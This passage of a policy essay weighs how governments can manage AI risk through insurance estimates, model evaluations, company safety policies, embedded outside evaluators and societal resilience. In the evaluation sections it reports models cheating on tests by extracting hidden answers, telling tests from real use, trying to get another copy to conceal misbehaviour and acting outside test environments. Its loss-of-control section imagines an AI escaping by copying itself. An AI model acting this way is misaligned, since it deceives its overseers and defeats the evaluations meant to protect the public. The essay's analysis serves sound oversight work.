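But the data call collects only loss estimates, so it does not test whether insurers can estimate the odds, which is what critics of prediction doubt. Carpenter argues that underwriting would reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. Loss estimates alone cannot do that, because the least plausible events may also be the most expensive.

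Planners can use an underwriter's probability estimate even if they doubt it. In the 2007 study of terrorism insurance, RAND started with a risk-modelling firm's estimate of the likelihood of a large attack and calculated the cost to taxpayers if the true figure were higher or lower. Members of Congress could see how wrong the estimate would have to be before renewing the law was no longer worthwhile. A government could do the same with an estimate for AI-enabled cyberattacks, and keep a safeguard that would be worth its cost even if attacks were ten times rarer than the underwriters thought. The method is much less useful for human extinction, because people disagree about the probability by far more than a factor of ten.

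## How much can evaluations of AI models tell governments?

A tester can give an AI model a dangerous task and see what happens, whereas an underwriter can only estimate how likely the model is to cause harm. Testing does not prevent harm itself, but people can use the results to decide when to use the other measures in a portfolio. For example, a company can decide when to add safeguards to a model, and a government can judge whether it has reached a signpost and should change its plan.

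### Capabilities, behaviour and safeguards

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested successive models on a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to capture. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model released before 2026 completed all the steps. Two models released in April 2026 did so, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Uplift studies also measure capability, by comparing how well volunteers do a task, such as a laboratory procedure, with and without a model's help.

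Tests of behaviour measure what a model tends to do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of evaluators looking for models that try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. A capability test cannot replace a test of behaviour, because a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so, or may try often but clumsily.

Tests of safeguards examine the protections around a model. Testers may try to trick the model into giving information it should withhold, or check whether a monitoring program detects misbehaviour. The results hold only while the safeguards stay in place. They provide little assurance about an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards.

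### Turning a result into an action

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated capability or event is observed. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out a version in which a company whose model has a certain capability must have certain protections in place. This doesn't require forecasting a date, so an expert who expects AI to help novices build biological weapons next year and one who expects it in 2045 can agree today on what a company should do when it happens, provided they accept the same test for that capability.

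Tests make errors, however. Imagine a government that gives a new model a 10% chance of having a dangerous capability. Its test catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 95% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous, and 20 of those would pass, along with 855 of the 900 harmless ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after passing is:

20/(20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

Now let the test catch only 40% of dangerous models, because they behave differently when someone is testing them. Sixty of them would pass, and the chance would be:

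60/(60 + 855) ≈ 6.6%

A pass on the weaker test lowers the estimated risk by only about a third. A pass also doesn't settle disagreements between people whose initial estimates were far apart. With the better test, someone who began at 1% ends at 0.2%, and someone who began at 50% ends at 17%.

The test's value depends on how the government uses the result. Assume that a dangerous model released without safeguards does 100 units of harm, and that safeguards cost 5 units per model and always work.

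| Policy | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|
| Never add safeguards | 10 |
| Always add safeguards | 5 |
| Add them only if the model fails a test that catches 80% | 2.6 |
| Add them only if the model fails a test that catches 40% | 6.4 |

The better test nearly halves the loss, because the government can safely skip the safeguards for most models. With the weaker test, the government should add safeguards even to models that pass, since a 6.6% chance of losing 100 units is worse than a certain loss of 5. The test result then has no value because it doesn't affect the decision. The weaker test does harm if the government wrongly believes that it catches 80% of dangerous models. The government will then skip the safeguards for models that pass and lose 6.4 units per model, compared with 5 if it had used no test.

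### Why a dangerous model may pass

Nobody knows what share of the most serious dangers evaluations catch, and there are reasons to think that share is falling. Bengio and colleagues find that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Good test results may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves once people are using it.

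METR (2026) ran into both problems in June, when it estimated how long a software task (in hours of human work) OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. A government that had set a signpost at 24 hours could not have told whether the model had passed it.

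METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so its independent evaluation depended partly on the developer's evidence.

METR also saw the model reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and disclosed these incidents, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch worse ones too. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean result could therefore mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour, and repeating the same test could not show which. METR thinks finding out would take deep access to a company's internal systems.

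Testing just before release can also be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught recent incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments, because the incidents happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the company's own staff are using might also tamper with its successor.

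Some models pass only because testers did not try hard enough. On the simulated network, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A well-funded attacker could spend more than the testers did. Testers can also make too few attempts. Anterola and colleagues list several models that failed all ten attempts as having a success rate below 5%, but ten attempts are too few to show that. A model that succeeded one time in five would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

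Biological risk is even harder to evaluate, because the outcome that matters happens in a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Comparing companies' evidence is also difficult. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which no company's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

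In unclear cases, Anthropic has added the safeguards anyway. In effect, this makes the test stricter, so it catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. False alarms matter much more if they halt training than if they only lead to a filter on questions about pathogens. Supporters of a halt therefore need either better tests or an argument that does not depend on tests.

### Different companies, different thresholds

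Even a perfect test needs a threshold, and companies set different ones. METR compared 12 companies' safety policies and found that nine included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

Anterola and colleagues examined the wording on cyberattacks in AI companies' policies. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". One of OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version described the worrying capability but left the exact threshold undecided, and the new one dropped the category.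 Anthropic still runs the tests and may act on the results, but it has made no promise that outsiders could hold it to.

Companies tend to use private tests, so outsiders often cannot verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company with strict thresholds may then fall behind one that has vague thresholds but claims to be equally careful. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework will effectively reduce risk to society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

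Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that any model able to complete the whole attack on the simulated network within a fixed budget should trigger stronger safeguards. To prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the matter, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with their method of calculating the interval, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would trigger the rule in 40% of evaluations with ten attempts and 92% of those with fifty. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance, which at least treats every company alike.

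They also try to convert test results into harm by multiplying the number of attempted attacks, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. The simulated network provides evidence only about the chance of success, so they use their own assumptions for much of the rest. Under those assumptions, a company with a model like Mythos Preview would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The figure is illustrative, but it shows why a threshold for the model alone is not enough, because the same model may be acceptable for a few vetted customers but not as a download. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number.

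### A promise that changed

The best-known if-then commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. The first version paired levels of capability with required safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

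To comply with the policy, Anthropic developed better filters against chemical and biological misuse and began using them in May 2025, at a cost it describes as reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding scheme that matches safeguards to capabilities is now among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic publishes the goals for its own safety work in a roadmap and will grade its progress towards them, but it does not treat them as hard commitments. It also promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances.

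Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report's judgement that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

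These are respectable reasons, and a promise that Anthropic could not keep would have given false reassurance. But an if-then commitment is meant to settle on an action before it becomes difficult, and Anthropic loosened its promise before reaching the levels at which it would have been hardest to keep. A government that had counted on a pause as one layer of protection would have lost that layer without anyone breaking a rule, and competitive pressure might have removed others at the same time. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

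Governments can still learn from voluntary policies. Anthropic's risk reports must discuss the gaps between its own measures and those it recommends for the industry, and a legislator could find that discussion more useful than a pledge. But if a government needs a particular result to lead to a particular action, it cannot leave the decision to the company that would bear the burden of acting.

### Who tests, and on what terms

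A government institute can run the same test on competing companies' models, as Britain's has done with its simulated network, and does not need the companies' money. But unless the law compels companies to cooperate, the institute depends on them for access to models before release. Private evaluators can test open-weight models without permission, as METR did with several Chinese models in 2025, but they too need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model or learn how the company trained it.

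Companies widened that access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, and compared the arrangement to regulators' placement of resident examiners in large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six-member team with workspace and equipment. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. The table compares three of these arrangements with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

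| Evaluator and company | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI (June) | Remote use of one model, including its unedited reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information |
| METR, Anthropic (October) | Six people with office space and internal tools | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require redactions |
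| Apollo Research, OpenAI (November) | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; what its staff say needs its formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce, OpenAI (from December) | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI is giving outside researchers less than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said they would get. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers disappointed. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and decides on any request for further access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the four organisations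 good choices and the investigations valuable, but thinks the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz sees Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, as closer to contract work.

Even when evaluators get generous access, the public may learn little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, although METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers do know that evidence is missing, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings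 depended on them. Transluce will likewise report which requests OpenAI declined. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A finding based on secret evidence is hard for others to repeat.

### Do evaluations lend companies credibility they have not earned?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit, and a bank examiner, unlike METR, has the power of the state behind them. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a comparable check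 is so misleading that it looks like an attempt to avoid real oversight.

The worry is plausible even if nobody intends to deceive. Legislators may see less need for a law if they believe inspectors are already working inside the companies. Like the weak test in the example, a favourable evaluation would then do harm by persuading people to skip a precaution they would otherwise have taken.

METR has not encouraged this belief. It wrote that the public should not treat its June evaluation as robust formal oversight, and *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies provide access and computing. This is a better defense of METR than of the arrangement, because Anthropic, not METR, drew the comparison with bank examiners,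 and a company's announcement is likely to reach more people than an evaluator's footnote.

The alternative to voluntary outside evaluation today is mostly companies testing their own models in private. METR found and published the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, and legislators can learn from its account of the redactions at Anthropic what kind of evidence they would need legal powers to obtain. Voluntary evaluation could lead to such powers or take their place, depending on politics, and the record so far is mixed. Anthropic points out that policies like its own helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union that require developers to publish safety frameworks. But as Anterola and colleagues observe, California's law penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework, so a company can avoid the penalty by promising less.

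## How far can societal resilience limit the harm?

A dangerous AI capability may spread even if evaluators do their job well. A developer may have made few safety commitments, or someone may download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Resilience is what the rest of society can do to limit the damage, and much of it works regardless of which model caused it.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

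*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) breaks the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Safeguards and licences for AI models act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the spread as given and acts on the other three, by avoiding dangerous use, defending against the initial harm and remedying the wider effects.

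A criminal might use AI to write e-mails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing passwords. The manufacturer can avoid some attempts by keeping staff contact details private, and the state can deter others by punishing offenders. As a defence, the manufacturer can train staff to recognise such e-mails and give very few employees access to the most sensitive files. It can also prepare a remedy by storing false documents among the real ones, so that stolen designs are less useful to a foreign army. For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup generators in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

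One reason to adapt is that restrictions on models get harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Regulators would have to supervise smaller and smaller developers. Restrictions also block good uses, since a filter on questions about viruses hinders medical students too.

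Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which a society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep this cycle going. The cycle can be slow. For example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its harm was widely understood. The framework helps people think of measures, but it does not show how much harm each would prevent, and Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples.

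### Finding and fixing software flaws

To fix a software flaw, someone has to find it, check that it is real and report it to the program's maintainers, who then write a patch. Attackers can exploit the flaw until users install the patch.

AI has sped up the first step, finding flaws, much more than the other steps. If a program's maintainers can fix ten flaws a week, they will fix 260 in 26 weeks, whether an AI model finds 300 or 3,000. The longer list helps only if somebody has time to put the worst flaws first.

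Fixing some of the flaws may also achieve less than it seems to. If a program has *n* serious flaws and an attacker has an independent 30% chance of finding each one, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is:

1 − 0.7ⁿ

With ten flaws, this is 97%. Fixing five of them lowers it only to 83%, while fixing nine lowers it to 30%. The last few repairs lower it the most, so a defender who fixes only half the flaws gains little.

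The calculation is too pessimistic if attackers and defenders use similar AI models, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. Defenders who search first can then fix the flaws that attackers would have found. Similarity between models makes layers of protection fail together, but here it helps defenders, though only if they have a head start.

A patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Firefox, whose developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. Writing patches faster therefore helps little unless users also receive them faster.

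### The window before a capability spreads

New capabilities usually appear first in closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and later in open-weight models. Defenders can use the time in between to prepare if they get access to the closed model or at least a warning.

In cybersecurity, the window before open-weight models match the best closed ones is about half a year. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The gap is smaller on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated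 on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind.

The danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every three months, as METR's measurements suggest, a six-month lag amounts to a fourfold difference in task length. Defenders then have to prepare for a larger jump in capability in those six months than they would if progress were slow. The lag can also disappear without warning if someone steals or leaks a closed model.

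### What defenders did with the time

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use such a window. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June.

The window lasted seven months at most. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as good at simulated attacks as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April, anyone could download a rough equivalent of Mythos Preview by November. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

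Companies that own their code seem to have used the time well. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report from May, states that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as it had found two releases earlier with an older model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws found from April to July, but Anthropic did not give a matching number of repairs.

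Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. These were its figures for serious flaws in May:

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers, some without a prior check | 530 |
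| Patched | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities in Anthropic's public ledger as of November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the eight weeks to 2 November, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities.

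These numbers understate what the project achieved. The ledger covers only open-source software, so it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. It may also be incomplete, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But the evidence of success comes mainly from Anthropic, and in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that the company withholds details.

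VulnCheck doubts that the flaws were very dangerous, because attackers had exploited only two of the 442. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time or because attackers did not yet have good enough models. Showing that Glasswing prevented attacks would require an estimate of how many would have succeeded without it, and none of these counts includes one.

The project shows that additional funding should go to checking and patching flaws in open-source software. Business customers using a publicly available Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. Open-source maintainers, however, needed more people to check reports and write patches, and another scanner would only have lengthened their queue.

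Pressure on defenders grew in the autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaws that people in the industry called "Black October". Emergency responders were reportedly strained. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money were going into repairs, but it could equally mean that the system has little spare capacity.

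### Biological attacks

AI may give an attacker knowledge, but a biological attack also takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend intervening at these later steps, which would help prevent attacks whether or not the attacker uses AI.

The first opportunity to stop an attacker comes when they order synthetic DNA. The supplier can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Because an attacker might use AI to redesign a sequence until it no longer resembles anything on the list, suppliers have to keep updating their screening software. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest asking trusted experts to try to obtain dangerous compounds, to find gaps before an attacker does.

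If an attacker still manages to cause an outbreak, early detection matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. When infections double every week, detecting the outbreak three weeks sooner means the response starts with an eighth as many people infected. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test patients' samples or sewage for new pathogens.

To shrink an outbreak, countermeasures have to bring the average number of people each patient infects below one. Suppose it starts at three. Masks that halve transmission would lower it to 1.5, and better ventilation that cuts transmission by 40% would lower it to 1.8, so the outbreak would keep growing with either measure alone. Together they would lower it to 0.9, and the outbreak would shrink.

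Defenders are in a weaker position against biological threats than in cybersecurity. A software patch can reach millions of computers within days at almost no cost, whereas a vaccine needs development, trials, factories and staff to inject it. Half a year may be enough to secure a browser but not to build a vaccine factory. Defenders may also have little time to prepare. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, and that it refused none of the risky tasks it was given. Masks, ventilation and screening of DNA orders therefore deserve priority over measures that can't start until someone has identified the pathogen.

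### One chokepoint or many defences?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think AI policy should centre on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reject what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Examples are licences for developers, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models.

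One argument for societal resilience is that a model asked for a persuasive e-mail cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal. Safeguards strict enough to stop the criminal will also block the marketer. An e-mail filter or a secure browser can stop the attack without anyone having to identify the user, and it works whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that nonproliferation depends on a single chokepoint. If someone leaks a model or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the protection disappears, and a society that relied on it has no other defense. Limits on nuclear weapons work to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They say AI has no equivalent, so restrictions would have to become more and more severe to keep working. The restrictions would also leave fewer AI companies, so a flaw in one company's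 model would affect more products.

The 2026 essay answers the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of such action:

- It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that has not yet happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through emergency declarations.

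The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later withdrew the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When the first computer worms spread across the internet, companies improved patching and rewarded people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the adjustment was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

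The marks are a good test of how much a measure intrudes on freedom, but not of whether it would work or how bad the danger is. A measure with all three marks could still be right if the alternative were a catastrophe. The disaster feared in the encryption example did not happen, so that example is weak evidence about a technology that might cause one.

Efforts to build resilience can also face chokepoints. Thousands of organisations depend on the same open-source programs, and Glasswing found that a small number of overworked maintainers limited how quickly all these organisations could become safer.

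In that case restriction and resilience also worked together, because withholding the model gave defenders time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help in the short run, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. They mainly disagree with people who want restrictions to last. Official opinion on cyberattacks seems to be moving toward their view. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning that Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets as an admission that governments can no longer confine these capabilities to benign users.

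The weakest part of the case for resilience is its reliance on governments, as Kapoor and Narayanan largely admit. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a restriction may need only one decision by the executive. Their 2025 essay adds that governments have long been said to underinvest massively in areas such as pandemic prevention. They would rather improve ordinary policymaking than give up on it, but that may take longer than the few months of delay they expect from restrictions.

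Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals could also backfire. They sort resilience policies into four groups and regard three as no-regret. Policies in these three groups include early-warning systems, research funding and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group includes promoting competition and open-weight models, which would prevent a few companies from controlling AI. But they concede that this might make it harder to control a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course.

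### If AI moves too fast for defenders

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. The group expects that within two to ten years AI systems will improve themselves in a loop until they far surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through important work because organisations are careful. The AI Futures Project answers that the least careful users determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals took years to consider special-purpose AI tools, but 76% of doctors in one study were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

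Speed matters even more for attackers, since a criminal does not need a hospital committee's approval, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out. They rely on defenders having tools at least as good as the attackers' and better access to their own systems. Glasswing supports their view on finding flaws but their critics' view on fixing flaws, because the steps that people still do by hand delay defenders more than attackers.

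The AI Futures Project's deeper objection is that defences work against some opponents and not others. Good passwords and e-mail filters stop ordinary criminals, but not a national intelligence service determined to reach one particular person. Intelligence agencies therefore also try to make sure that their own staff are not working for the enemy. By analogy, society should make sure that advanced AI systems are not inclined to attack it, instead of relying on its defences to stop them.

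Past technologies cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about whether AI will soon be unlike them. The rapid growth in the tasks that AI can complete supports the AI Futures Project's view on the pace of progress, but it does not prove that a self-improvement loop will follow. If AI far surpasses people, defenders will need AI systems of similar ability, and these will protect society only if they are trustworthy. Resilience would then depend on alignment research and could not replace it.

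### Measuring resilience

A government that wants to invest in resilience needs to know where it is weak. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose indicators of three things, which they apply to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks:

| | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Reliance on digital services; poor population health |
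| Coping capacity | Resources for the immediate response | Cybersecurity staff; speed of patching; medical stockpiles |
| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term policies that reduce the risk | Training of specialists; screening of DNA orders |

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, found possible weaknesses in medical stockpiles, in screening and in the government's own cybersecurity. It did not produce a score, and it could not show whether Australia was well prepared, because nobody has defined an adequate level of resilience to AI and there were no comparable results for other countries. The trial found a useful index of health security but no cybersecurity index with enough detail.

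These indicators mostly count resources, which may fail in a crisis. Britain, for example, had a reputation for pandemic preparedness in 2019 but struggled when COVID-19 arrived. A health ministry could learn more by measuring performance, such as how many days its hospitals take to install an urgent security patch, and comparing that with how quickly attackers can exploit the flaw.

Efforts so far are uneven and largely untested. Large software companies have early access to the best models and the staff to act on the results, while Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places that remain poorly defended. Few of the defences have faced an AI-enabled attack on the scale planners fear.

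### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Governments might spend more on resilience if they saw it as a way to get ahead of their rivals. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, that they should see it that way. Accidents and misuse will offset part of the benefits of AI, so the country that gains most in the long run may be the one with the most benefits left after the damage, rather than the first to develop advanced AI. Jackson finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies both mention managing risks, but neither treats it as a source of national advantage.

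In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up whose costs from AI incidents are 5% lower eventually overtakes the winner. Jackson gives no figures for benefits, but some made-up ones show when this would happen. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner starts three years earlier.

| Winner's yearly cost from incidents | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | Time for the runner-up to catch up after starting |
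|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 240 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | About 7 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Immediately, since the winner has only made losses |

The argument is therefore strong if AI causes nearly as much damage as benefit, and very weak if the damage is modest. A government that expects modest damage would need another reason to invest. The example also assumes that the runner-up's extra resilience costs nothing.

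National advantage also motivates some measures better than others. A country gains on its rivals by keeping its own hospitals running during an attack, but if it pays to repair open-source software, its rivals get the same patches free. Competition alone may therefore leave the software's maintainers short of money, even though their work protects more people.

### Loss of control

Resilience can help in the early stages of a loss of control. An AI agent that escapes and tries to copy itself onto other computers needs security flaws to exploit, so patching them hinders it as it would a criminal hacker. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the same defences to protect against both misaligned AI and criminals, though they regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

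Resilience also reduces the harm from switching off an AI system. If a hospital can work for a week with offline records and without AI, officials can shut down a dangerous model without putting the hospital's patients at risk. Otherwise, they may delay the shutdown until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Bernardi and colleagues consider a slower danger, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make them better or more cheaply. To avoid this, a state could keep AI out of some decisions until it has proved trustworthy. To defend against the danger, the state could require human approval and rigorous audits. As a remedy, agencies could remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, much as competition authorities intervene against companies that harm consumers. But this remedy works only while people still control the agencies.

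Resilience would probably fail against a hostile AI system far more capable than people, since the system could anticipate the defences and people might get no second chance. But resilience might delay the point at which AI systems become uncontrollable. The AI Futures Project, despite its doubts, values ordinary controls for this reason. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through.

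## What must governments be able to do themselves?

A control system that gives people time to respond is useful only if somebody can act before that time runs out. For example, a company's unreleased model might copy itself onto rented cloud computers and start breaking into other networks, a case similar to one that Mengesha and colleagues describe. To respond in time, a government has to know who would notice, which agency would take charge, what legal power it would use, who would switch off the machines and who would restore the disrupted services.

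### An AI model on rented computers

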